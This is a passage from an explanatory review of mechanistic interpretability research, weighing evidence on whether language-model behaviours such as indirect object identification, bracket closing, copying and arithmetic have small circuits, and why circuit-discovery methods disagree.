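The graphs show how strongly one piece influences another on a particular sentence, but not the function that connects them. One piece on the main pathway from "princess" to "her" responds to scientific text as well as words about women, so it still seems to be polysemantic. A commenter on the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* raised the concern that the method favours pieces that matter on few words, whereas the most important mechanisms may be active on many. The method did find the two previous-token pieces, which both matter on more than 96% of words, and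 this partly answers the concern.

### Models trained to be sparse

Gao and colleagues instead trained models that should be easy to take apart. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

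The models were trained on Python code and tested on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a learned mask removed as many nodes as possible while keeping the task loss below a target. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 edges.

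For one task, Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuit predicted new behaviour. The model has to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The circuit does this by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would cause a mistake, and that a very long list would cause another by diluting the signal. The model made both mistakes. This is better evidence than a faithfulness score, because they had not used these inputs to find the circuit.

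The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models. Making a model of fixed size sparser also makes it less capable. A larger model can recover some of the lost ability, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

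#### Interpretable but unfaithful

A replication in 2026 tested the same approach on three English tasks: matching a pronoun to a name, a simplified version of IOI, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on the first two tasks, but the result was mixed on the third. The circuits also looked interpretable. However, four further results cast doubt on whether they described what the models were doing:

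- The search could find a circuit for a nonsense task. It had to output "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, which the model had no reason to have learned. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real pronoun task.
- In one pronoun circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, although in the full model it attended strongly to the name.
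- Some nodes played different roles inside and outside the circuit. One distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.
- Circuits from different random seeds generalised differently. The search used only IOI sentences in which the two names had opposite genders. On sentences with two names of the same gender, the full model gave the right answer 81% of the time, while many of the circuits almost always gave the wrong one.

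The second result resembles the three-edge IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, whose wiring also forces a head to attend evenly to every position.

These results are stronger evidence against the circuit search method than against sparse training. The replication also mostly used zero ablation, because that gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. Gao and colleagues' successful predictions for the bracket task suggest that at least some of their circuits are real. But the factor of 16 compares the smallest circuits that the search could find in each kind of model. If the search finds shortcuts more easily in sparse models, the true difference could be smaller.

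#### From sparse models to ordinary ones

The sparse models show that a network can do these tasks with a small circuit, but not that ordinary networks do. On the same tasks, ordinary models needed circuits 16 times as large. This may be because an ordinary model runs much the same small computation in superposition, which makes the circuit look large when one counts neurons. Or the model may solve the task in a more distributed way, because nothing in its training discouraged this.

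The amount of compute required suggests that ordinary models gain a lot from dense weights. That gain could come from packing many sparse computations together or from using computations that are not sparse, so this evidence doesn't settle the question either.

Gao and colleagues made a first attempt to connect sparse and ordinary models. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. They then changed a node in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect.

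This shows that the ordinary model contains usable information about the type of quotation mark. It is weaker evidence that the ordinary model processes that information as the sparse model does, because training rewarded the sparse model for matching the ordinary one at the points where the bridges connect. Two models can pass the same information from layer to layer but compute it differently in between. A stronger test would use the sparse circuit to predict a new mistake, as in the bracket task, and check whether the ordinary model makes it.

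### What would count against the view

Without restrictions on what counts as a unit, the view can't be false. If the whole model counts as a single unit, every behaviour has a circuit of size one. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which each training example is given its own invented set of weights that produces the right output, and each set counts as one unit. Each input would then need exactly one unit, but the units would amount to a table of memorised answers and reveal nothing about how the model works.

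One safeguard is to count the size of the dictionary as well as the size of the circuit. Specifying which k of N units are in the circuit takes log₂ C(N, k) bits, where C(N, k) is the number of possible choices. Picking 100 units out of 10,000 takes about 803 bits, and picking 50 out of a million takes about 782. The second circuit has half as many parts but is hardly any simpler to specify, even without including the information needed to describe the million units.

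Another safeguard is to fix the units before choosing the behaviour, so that nobody can design them to make its circuit small. The units should also reproduce the model's activity without a large error, and the circuit should still produce the behaviour when only some of the parts outside it are turned off. These restrictions make the view falsifiable. If circuits still needed a large share of the units to be highly faithful, the behaviours would not be sparse in those units. Someone could always propose another kind of unit, but each failure would make the view less plausible.

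Units should also recur when researchers repeat the procedure that finds them. Bushnaq and colleagues ran several procedures twice with different random seeds, matched each unit to the most similar one in the other run, and averaged the cosine similarities (1 means the same direction). The average was 0.81 for transcoders trained in the standard way and 0.61 for cross-layer transcoders. For the pieces of the weights, it was 0.52 for the reading directions and 0.48 for the writing directions, compared with about 0.13 before training. The procedure that splits up the weights therefore finds some of the same structure each time, but two researchers who used it would start their search for a circuit with noticeably different units.

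Low similarity also weakens some of the evidence against feature splitting. Only 2.7% of the pieces in a small decomposition had two or more matches in a larger one, compared with 57% for transcoders. But a match required a similarity above 0.5, and the average best match between seeds was slightly below that, so many pieces may have had no match at all. When Bushnaq and colleagues made eight times as many pieces available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, which is better evidence that the pieces don't split.

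They are unsure how much weight to give consistency between seeds, because a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, units could have the same redundancy that Chen and colleagues propose for circuits, and better units might not lead researchers to a single answer.

If the view explains the disagreement, methods should also agree more in the right units than in heads or neurons. Arora and colleagues' comparison offers some indirect evidence for this. Switching from integrated gradients to RelP improved neuron circuits a great deal but made little difference to circuits of SAE features, so the choice of method mattered less for features, at least for faithfulness. However, two equally faithful circuits need not share any parts. Li and Subramani's results are less encouraging, since their SAE circuits varied about as much from one example to the next as their neuron circuits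 did.

A direct test would run EAP-IG and RelP on the same model, first with neurons and then with one fixed dictionary of features. It would compare circuits of equal faithfulness and adjust for chance overlap. If the methods agreed clearly more with features than with neurons across many behaviours, the choice of units would explain part of the disagreement. If agreement stayed the same in every set of units that met the restrictions above, the view would not explain the disagreement, even if the circuits turned out to be small.

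## The view that there is no small circuit

If the disagreement came from faulty methods, redundancy or badly chosen units, there would still be at least one small circuit to find. The remaining explanation is that no small circuit exists, and the methods disagree because neither one's short list of components could have been right.

### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make the general case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers. They class neural networks with the weather, living cells and minds as complex systems, which consist of "countless weak nonlinear connections between huge numbers of components". Meteorologists don't forecast by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Drivers often can't say why they picked one parking spot over the next, because too many small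 influences played a part. They argue that it is only an assumption that a model reasons through specific steps a person could grasp.

They also point out that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model should have been able to do the same. In their view, a short explanation would also leave out the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where many of the risks lie.

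Their other evidence is that models often behave much the same after losing entire layers, which they compare to the brain's adaptability. Opponents of localised function in brain science have long argued similarly that if the brain can lose a part and still perform a function, the function was not in that part alone.

The compression argument applies to whole models, not single behaviours. A model with a million behaviours could use 100 parts for each and still need terabytes. Surviving damage doesn't distinguish distributed computation from redundancy either, since a redundant model also keeps working when it loses a part. The point about edge cases is harder to answer. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a study of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model in which the parts identified for a task did worse when the task's format changed slightly, so other parts must have been involved.

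In an online debate about sparse circuits, one critic gave a more specific version of the view. The critic argued that nothing guarantees that a model uses only a few parts on a given input, so the smallest set that reproduces an answer won't be a faithful account of how the model got it. A correct explanation of GPT-2 small might have to include every head. If so, a method that returns a large circuit hasn't failed, because a small circuit would leave out heads the model uses.

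An opponent replied that, as far as anyone knows, superposition lets a layer perform more computations than it has neurons only if few of those computations run on any one input. The critic answered that this argument depends on how many "few" means. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons. If it could perform that many computations and ran 1% of them on each input, about 369 would run, which is more than two for every attention head. A model can therefore use a tiny share of its abilities on each input while all its heads take part.

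The critic also doubted that learned features would help when many heads vary independently. If ten heads can each do one of two things, a dictionary with one feature per combination needs 1,024 features, and that number doubles with each added head. A dictionary with two features per head would need only 20, but ten of them would be active at once, so a full explanation would still involve all ten heads.

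### Many weak contributions

Arithmetic is the best-studied case in which a model adds up many weak signals. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave four models, including Llama 3 8B and 70B, prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They patched each part in turn and found that few attention heads mattered but most MLP blocks did. The heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the middle and late MLP blocks produce the answer.

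Within those blocks, individual neurons follow rough rules. One neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. If a second neuron raises the scores of numbers between 140 and 160, and a third raises those of numbers ending in 8, only 158, the correct answer, is raised by all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", because no single neuron or rule does the subtraction.

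Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the relevant prompts by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The other rules often still produced the answer. Removing neurons for all the rules that applied to a given prompt lowered accuracy much further. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought it close to zero.

This looks like distributed computation because it needs most of the MLP blocks, but it uses very few of the neurons. In Llama 3 8B, 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 0.7% of the model's total, gave high faithfulness for one operator, although the test left the important heads and earlier blocks whole. About 45% of the important neurons for each operator are unique to that operator, so a circuit for all of arithmetic would be larger than a circuit for one operator.

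Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that Pythia-2.8B recalls facts through a similar sum. Given "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome", even when the question is about something else. Other heads attend to "country" and promote many countries. A third group does both, and MLP blocks also promote countries in general. If the Colosseum heads add 2 to both "Italy" and "Rome", and the country heads add 2 to both "Italy" and "Spain", then "Italy" has the highest total, 4, although each group promotes another answer equally.

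This is weak evidence that no small circuit exists, because it involves only four kinds of contribution. But it is another example of how patching can make a circuit look smaller than it is. The country heads promote the same countries whatever the subject is, so patching with a corrupted prompt about another landmark won't reveal them. Chughtai and colleagues make the same criticism of the IOI circuit, which leaves out the parts of the model that establish that the next word should be a name.

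Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) later found weaker and noisier contributions in *Failure by Interference*, which studied how seven models close one to four brackets at the end of a line of Python. Most heads and neurons promoted wrong closing tokens along with the right one, and few promoted the right one reliably. The researchers conclude that the answer comes from the combined effect of many unselective components.

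But one head in CodeLlama 7B picked the right token almost every time on all four versions of the task, while the full model averaged 96% accuracy. Strengthening the more reliable parts raised some models' accuracy from 0% to around 100%. So a few parts can contain enough information for the right answer even when many others affect the model's output.

### What a short list leaves out

Averages over many prompts can also make a mechanism look smaller than it is. The online report *How do SAE circuits fail* examined how a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model names the first letter of words that start with E. It used an SAE with about 16,000 features and scored each feature by its estimated effect on the answer. Averaged over 5,000 prompts, two features scored about ten times higher than any other. But on roughly 20% of the prompts, a different feature was the most important.

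The missing feature had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with either main feature in only 6% of these failures. The report concludes that the computation is "diffuse". But almost a quarter of all the SAE's features pass that threshold, roughly the share expected for random directions in about 2,000 dimensions. Most pairs of features are nearly orthogonal, so the low similarity shows only that the missing features aren't near-copies of the main ones.

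The 20% failure rate is more informative because it suggests that a short list of features covers most words, while many other features each cover a few. For example, a feature for elephants might take over promoting "E" on the word "elephant". The report offers this and backup features as possible explanations but tests neither. It also includes no run of the model with only the two main features, so the failures may not all be wrong answers.

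In another project, researchers tried to explain individual predictions by GPT-2 small, using the method of Marks and colleagues to trace edges between SAE features. On five familiar phrases, such as "To be or not to be, that is the", they looked at the feature with the largest effect just before the output. It matched the model's top prediction in only two cases. They traced the strongest influences in those two cases one step further back and found two features with no clear meaning and one for casual exclamations.

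This failure to explain the behaviour does not measure the size of its circuit. The researchers attributed the failure to SAEs that approximate each layer separately, and expected dictionaries spanning several layers to do better. Five prompts also can't show whether it came from the model's computation or the choice of features.

### Measuring how many parts a behaviour needs

The direct way to test the view is to plot faithfulness against circuit size. For each k, one builds the best available circuit of k units and measures its faithfulness F(k). The number of units needed for a target f is

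N(f) = the smallest k for which F(k) ≥ f

In a network that does a task with one chain of 20 edges, N is 20 whether the target is 80%, 90% or 99%. If 1,000 edges contribute equally, N is 800, 900 and 990 for the same targets. Many networks could lie between these extremes. Suppose the effects of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges add up, and the second-largest is half the largest, the third-largest a third, and so on. Reaching 80% would take about 3,600 edges (11% of the total), reaching 90% about 10,900, and reaching 99% about 29,100 (90% of the total). A single threshold therefore isn't enough to tell whether the circuit is small.

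A second curve, for randomly chosen circuits, serves as a baseline. If all units contribute equally, the best k units do no better than k units chosen at random. The further the curve for the best units lies above the random curve, the more concentrated the computation is.

In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) measured such curves for IOI. He further trained copies of GPT-2 small on web text, some normally and some adversarially. In adversarial training, an optimiser perturbs the numbers that represent each word to make the model's predictions worse, and the model learns to withstand this. All the copies trained on the first collection of text still got over 99% of IOI sentences right. The table gives the number of edges at which EAP-IG's circuits first reached each level of faithfulness.

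| Further training | 70% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText, normal | 512 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| OpenWebText, adversarial | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| FineWeb, normal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| FineWeb, adversarial | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The normally trained copies reach 85% with 3% of their edges, but reaching 95% takes up to half of them on one collection of text and up to a quarter on the other. Since the sizes tested double at each step, the true numbers could be little more than half as large. A defender of the view would expect this pattern, in which a small core does most of the task and thousands of other edges supply the rest. However, the adversarially trained copies reach 95% with 6% of their edges. IOI therefore doesn't require so many extra edges, and the number needed depends on how the model learned.

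Elimadi's faithfulness percentages are also weaker results than they seem. His corrupted sentences swap the two names, which should turn a logit difference of 3.5 into one of about −3.5. Since that counts as 0% faithfulness, a circuit at 50% has a logit difference of about zero, and a circuit at 85% has about 70% of the original difference. In the normally trained copy, it takes 343 of the 12,288 SAE features from one layer to account for 90% of the total estimated effect on IOI. That is less than 3% of the features, but the 90% is a share of estimated effects and does not measure faithfulness.

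#### The curve depends on the method

N(f) should refer to the best circuit of each size, but a method may not find it. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, plain EAP's circuits with 5% of GPT-2's edges had faithfulness between −0.85 and 0.40 on the IOI variants used to find them. EAP's results alone would suggest that IOI has no small circuit, but in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, Edge Pruning reached 85% with under 1% of the edges, far fewer than EAP-IG needed.

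The tail in Elimadi's curves may therefore consist partly of edges that EAP-IG ranked badly. If one needed edge is ranked 15,000th, the curve will stay low until the circuit has 15,000 edges, even if most of the others do nothing. A learned mask with a target of 95% or 99% would better test how long the tail is.

#### Harder tasks and larger models

Rai and colleagues compare across both difficulty and model size, which few studies do. They patched attention heads one at a time, ranked them by effect, and counted how many they needed for a faithfulness of about 0.9. A head at one position in the text counts as one part, and all MLP blocks stay in the circuit. The dashes mark versions of the task that a model almost never got right.

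| Model | 1 bracket | 2 brackets | 3 brackets | 4 brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1 | 1 | 1,264 | – |
| GPT-2 Medium | 15 | 11 | 3,454 | – |
| GPT-2 Large | 18 | 4,902 | 6,748 | – |
| GPT-2 XL | 10 | 8,179 | – | – |
| Llama 2 7B | 9 | 24 | 50 | – |
| CodeLlama 7B | 31 | 23 | 5 | 152 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6 | 5 | 146 | 157 |

The four-digit counts are the closest thing here to distributed computation. The prompts are only about 11 to 13 tokens long in GPT-2's vocabulary, so GPT-2 small has fewer than 2,000 combinations of head and position. A circuit with 1,264 of them contains more than half, as do the circuits with the other large counts. In the 7-billion-parameter models, even the hardest version uses only about 1%.

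Some of these numbers are implausible as measurements of the model. GPT-2 small and GPT-2 Large both close two brackets correctly every time, yet one needs a single head and the other needs 4,902. A ranking that places a few essential heads near the bottom would produce the same jump. Patching one head at a time tends to produce such rankings when heads can compensate for one another. Rai and colleagues also tried the faster gradient-based methods, which found no circuits with reasonable faithfulness.

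Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task shows why a larger model may need more edges but a smaller share of its total. The table converts the average shares of edges in ACDC's circuits into approximate counts, using each model's number of layers and heads and the same convention as for GPT-2 small.

| Pythia model | Edges in the model | Share in circuit | Edges in circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 3,600 | 30.9% | 1,100 |
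| 160M | 32,000 | 12.3% | 4,000 |
| 410M | 231,000 | 4.4% | 10,000 |
| 1B | 28,000 | 9.1% | 2,500 |
| 1.4B | 231,000 | 2.8% | 6,500 |

The share falls by a factor of 11 from the smallest model to the largest, while the number of edges rises about sixfold. The 1B model has fewer but wider layers than the 410M model, and its circuit has a quarter as many edges. So the number of edges follows the shape of the graph more closely than it follows the number of parameters. However, the circuits differ in faithfulness. They keep 80 to 89% of the smallest model's accuracy and 83 to 94% of the largest model's, but in the largest model their output probabilities are further from the full model's.

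Circuits in still larger models can also be a small share of a large graph. *GKnow* (2026), a study of how models handle gender, looked for circuits that recover at least 80% of performance in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It calls the circuits quite small because 10,000 edges are less than 1% of the total and even 100,000 are less than 7%. Whether 100,000 edges count as small depends on whether the aim is to show that most of the model is unnecessary or to find a circuit that a person can read.

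These curves come from short prompts with one-word answers, so they provide little evidence about whether circuits stay small when a model has to plan or reason over a long text, where the argument from complexity would be strongest.

### What a failed search can show

Finding a circuit that works proves that N(f) is no larger than that circuit's size, but a failed search for a small circuit proves much less because every method examines only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. GPT-2 small has more than 10^1,900 possible circuits of 1,000 edges. Showing that no small circuit exists would require a lower bound on N(f). If the effects of individual edges simply added up, the sum of the k largest would give that bound. But edges in real networks interact, so two that have no effect separately may have a decisive effect together.

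Without such a limit, the case that there is no small circuit has to be indirect. It would be fairly strong if several kinds of search, including learned masks, all needed a large share of the units, if this held for neurons and learned features as well as heads, and if the same searches found small circuits in comparable models known to contain them. None of the evidence above meets this standard. The result for the bracket task in the GPT-2 models comes closest in terms of circuit size, but it is based on one ranking method and one kind of unit.

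There is evidence that several simple tasks do have small circuits. Arora and colleagues found 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement, and Chen and colleagues found circuits for indirect object identification (IOI). These circuits may not be complete explanations, but that doesn't show that the behaviour needs the rest of the model.

A behaviour with no small circuit might still have a short explanation. In the imaginary network where 1,000 edges each add 0.0035, one sentence can describe what every edge does. There are partial examples in real models. Bushnaq and colleagues found two pieces of weight behind attention to the previous word, and both span several heads, so one rule covers all of those heads. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of their 3,200 neurons for each operator to a few types of rule, such as responding to a range of answers or to even numbers. They then used the rules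 to predict which neurons a given sum would depend on. Removing those neurons did far more damage than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply.

Arora and colleagues think a reasonably complete circuit of neurons is still too large for a person to interpret easily, and they propose grouping neurons that do similar work. Grouping would help only if the groups predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. A large circuit would be a much more serious problem for interpretability if its parts followed no common rule, and a curve of faithfulness against size can't show whether they follow one.

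## Whether circuits that differ compute the same thing

Two circuits can share few edges and still do the same computation. The four explanations first differ in how often they predict this. If the methods are at fault, they return inaccurate copies of one real circuit, so the edges that most of the copies share should reproduce nearly all of the behaviour. If the model is redundant, two circuits can each do the task with almost nothing in common. If no small circuit exists, the few edges that recur should reproduce much less than the full behaviour. If the units are wrong, two circuits might share their edges and still differ in what those edges carry.

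Researchers can compare circuits by what they do with a transfer test. They find one circuit on a set of inputs A and another on a set B, then measure the faithfulness of both on B:

shortfall = faithfulness of B's circuit on B − faithfulness of A's circuit on B

A large shortfall suggests that A's circuit lacks something that the inputs in B require. A small one shows only that the two circuits handle the same inputs. In the imaginary network with two separate chains of 20 edges, each chain works on every input, so both would pass any transfer test even though they share no edges. To learn whether two circuits work in the same way, researchers also have to check which edges they share.

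### Copying rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only the words. In their copying task, a sequence of words appears twice, and a Pythia model should predict the repeat. They took words from four frequency bands, from rare (about 2 occurrences per million tokens of training data) to common (about 100), and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition mixed the bands. For each pairing of the five models and five conditions, they drew three separate sets of sequences and ran ACDC on each, which gave 75 circuits.

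The table shows how much these circuits overlap. The last column repeats the overlap between ACDC and EAP-IG at equal size.

| Pythia model | ACDC twice, same band | ACDC twice, different bands | ACDC and EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

Repeating ACDC on new sequences from the same band produces a very different circuit. In the largest model, two such circuits share about 56% of their edges. Changing the band lowers the overlap by only 0.01 to 0.03. Changing the method lowers it further, but in the four larger models most of the shortfall from perfect agreement is present even when the method stays the same.

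ACDC varied far more here than EAP-IG did in Méloux and colleagues' study, where new datasets gave an overlap of 0.79. ACDC's greedy search may turn small differences in the data into different choices of edges. It also used 256 sequences per run in the two smallest models but only 64 in the largest, so smaller samples may partly explain why overlap fell as model size increased.

Within a band, the circuits nevertheless worked almost equally well on each other's inputs: a circuit from one set of sequences kept between 99% and 102% of its accuracy on another set. Transfer between bands was less even. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92% of common-word sequences right, but circuits from the two more common bands got 72% of rare-word sequences right, about 11 points less than the rarer bands' own circuits.

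Circuit size probably explains this asymmetry, because ACDC kept roughly 2,500 edges for rare words and 2,100 for common ones. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the experiment on subject–verb agreement, rarer nouns did not consistently give larger circuits, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

### The edges that recur

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for what the copying circuits have in common by counting how many of the five conditions selected each edge. The edges that all five selected reached 71% of the full circuits' accuracy by themselves in the smallest model, but only 14% in the largest. Adding the edges that three or four conditions selected closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70M parameters. On subject–verb agreement, similar sets of 28 to 367 edges, each selected by a majority of conditions, matched the full circuits' accuracy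 almost exactly.

This is what we would expect if most of the variation were noise around one circuit. The shared edges also make sense as a way to copy, since they include heads that attend to the previous word and induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. In the 1.4B model, all 25 heads that attend from the last position to the answer are in the core that all five conditions share.

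The removal tests are also evidence against fully separate circuits. Removing a circuit left the model with no correct answers in 69 of the 75 cases and one correct answer out of 225 in the other six. If the model had a second, independent circuit for copying, the model should have kept working unless ACDC had included parts of both circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC is noisy and that several different subsets of edges are enough for the task. They leave open whether the model itself contains independent paths. Testing that would require ablating several circuits together.

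Another of their tests is less convincing than it looks, because it doesn't seem to isolate the edges that only one band selected. They started from the edges that all five conditions share, added edges supposedly specific to one band, and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others. In the 1.4B model, it rose by 76 points on the same band and 73 points on the others, which would suggest that the added edges do nothing special for their own band. But in every model, the gain on the same band almost exactly equals the whole gap between the shared edges and the complete circuit. Edges that only one band selected can't account for that, because Bayat Makou and colleagues find elsewhere that such edges contribute almost nothing. The test therefore seems to have added all of the band's remaining edges, including many that other bands also selected, and those would be expected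 to help the other bands too.

While the model processed one sequence, they also replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a sequence in another band. In the four larger models, this swap changed the output to the other sequence's answer at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both sequences came from the same band. However, these figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was always one of the last three. By that point the stream may already contain the answer, so the swap could succeed even if different mechanisms had produced the answers in the two bands.

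#### A model with two known mechanisms

A failure to find different mechanisms is informative only if the tests could have detected them. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from earlier in the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating attention heads broke only copying and ablating MLP blocks broke only table lookup, so the two rules relied on different parts of the model.

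ACDC's circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. A circuit for one rule chose the right answer for the other rule 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between the two rules' answers.

The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms that use different kinds of parts. It is unclear whether they would detect two that share most of their parts, which seems more likely in a language model.

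All these transfer results keep only the edges that ACDC selected. The 85-point gain mentioned earlier comes from the 1.4B model, where keeping every outgoing edge raises the accuracy of the edges that all conditions share from 12% to about 97%. This looser test would make the incomplete shared core look like a nearly complete circuit. It would also give the same score to any two circuits whose edges start from the same parts, no matter where those edges end.

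### One task that is really several

Copying a rare word probably requires the same computation as copying a common one, but other tasks may combine inputs that the model handles differently. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao tested for such differences using variants of four tasks in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The tasks were IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in one of them.

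They wrote 32 variants that differed in wording, complexity or vocabulary. For each variant, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit with 5% of the model's edges, then tested the circuit on another variant that differed in one respect. They counted a transfer as a failure if its shortfall exceeded a noise level estimated by resampling the test sentences. The median noise level was 5.6 percentage points.

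| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs that fail both ways are the best evidence for different mechanisms. Three of them compare IOI sentences that use names with ones that use labels such as "Person X". In GPT-2 small, the names circuit had a faithfulness of 0.56 on labels, compared with 0.83 for the labels circuit. On names, the labels circuit scored 0.60 and the names circuit 0.73. The two circuits had an overlap of 0.30, compared with 0.58 for circuits from two halves of the same variant. But some of the seven pairs fail only narrowly. For one entity-binding pair in Qwen, one of the two shortfalls was 5.9 points and the noise level was 5.3.

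The 86 one-way transfers are weaker evidence. If A's circuit works on B but not the reverse, A's mechanism may include B's, or B's circuit may simply be worse. For example, EAP-IG's circuit for passive IOI sentences in GPT-2 small scored only 0.52 on those sentences, while its circuit for active sentences that mention the giver first scored 0.85 on the same passive sentences. The passive circuit also fell 13 points short on the active sentences, but a circuit that does so badly on its own inputs is poor evidence of a separate mechanism. The noise level doesn't account for this, because it reflects variation from new test sentences and not from the different circuit that EAP-IG might find on a new sample. Some failures are also small, with shortfalls of about 3 points at most for both one-way pairs on the addition task.

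Overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither.

#### Two mechanisms in one faithful circuit

Rai, Geva and Yao also mixed two tasks on purpose and ran EAP-IG on the combined data. The table shows the result for addition and entity binding in Llama, with every circuit limited to 5% of the edges.

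| Data used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither the addition circuit nor the entity-binding circuit works on the other's task, but the mixed circuit works on both. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its high scores could easily mistake two mechanisms for one. The size limit probably makes this mistake easier, since it allows 5% of Llama's roughly one million edges, or about 50,000, which may be enough for both mechanisms.

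If a behaviour involves several mechanisms, methods can disagree without any measurement error. Suppose 60% of sentences use one mechanism and 40% use another. Li and Subramani's rule, which keeps the parts that appear in at least half of the example circuits, would drop every part that only the second mechanism uses. A method that averages scores over all the sentences could keep those parts if their effects were large enough. Plain EAP's circuit for the mixture of addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

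A mixture of different kinds of sentences can't explain all the disagreement, because EAP-IG's and RelP's scores agree only weakly even on a single example.

One remedy is sorting the examples before looking for a circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao grouped examples whose important edges were similar, without using task labels. The groups separated different tasks perfectly. They also mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs that failed both ways, although for these the researchers set the number of groups in advance. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. Sorting therefore helps most when the mechanisms differ a lot.

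### Prompt families

IOI itself may combine more than one mechanism. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each sentence. Its method, ACC++, finds the signals that cause an attention head to attend to a particular position. It splits the output of every earlier part of the model into components along the directions that the head reads, then removes the components that contribute most until the head no longer attends strongly to that position. The removed components are the signals, and the method traces them back towards the input in the same way. Each edge in the resulting circuit therefore specifies both a connection and the signal it carries.

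The prompts covered 15 sentence wordings and both orders of the names. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear clusters, one for each order, and the wording made no visible difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller clusters that mostly followed the wording. A method that returns one IOI circuit for GPT-2 small therefore averages over at least two groups of sentences, which researchers call prompt families.

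The two GPT-2 families differ mainly in the signals their parts pass to each other. Head 9.9, one of the name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit, helps produce the answer in both but receives very different signals. For "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 uses this mark to find the name. When the correct name comes first, this mark doesn't help, and the head relies on more general signals about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues treat them only as suggestive. About 63% of the signals they examined in GPT-2 small had a description that fitted better than chance.

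Rai, Geva and Yao ran transfer tests on the same two name orders in GPT-2 small. The circuit from sentences where the correct name comes second had a faithfulness of 0.55 on the other order, compared with 0.59 for that order's own circuit. In the reverse direction, the transferred circuit scored 0.52, compared with 0.85 for the order's own circuit. So a circuit from one order can work on the other nearly as well as that order's own circuit, even though the two families use different signals.

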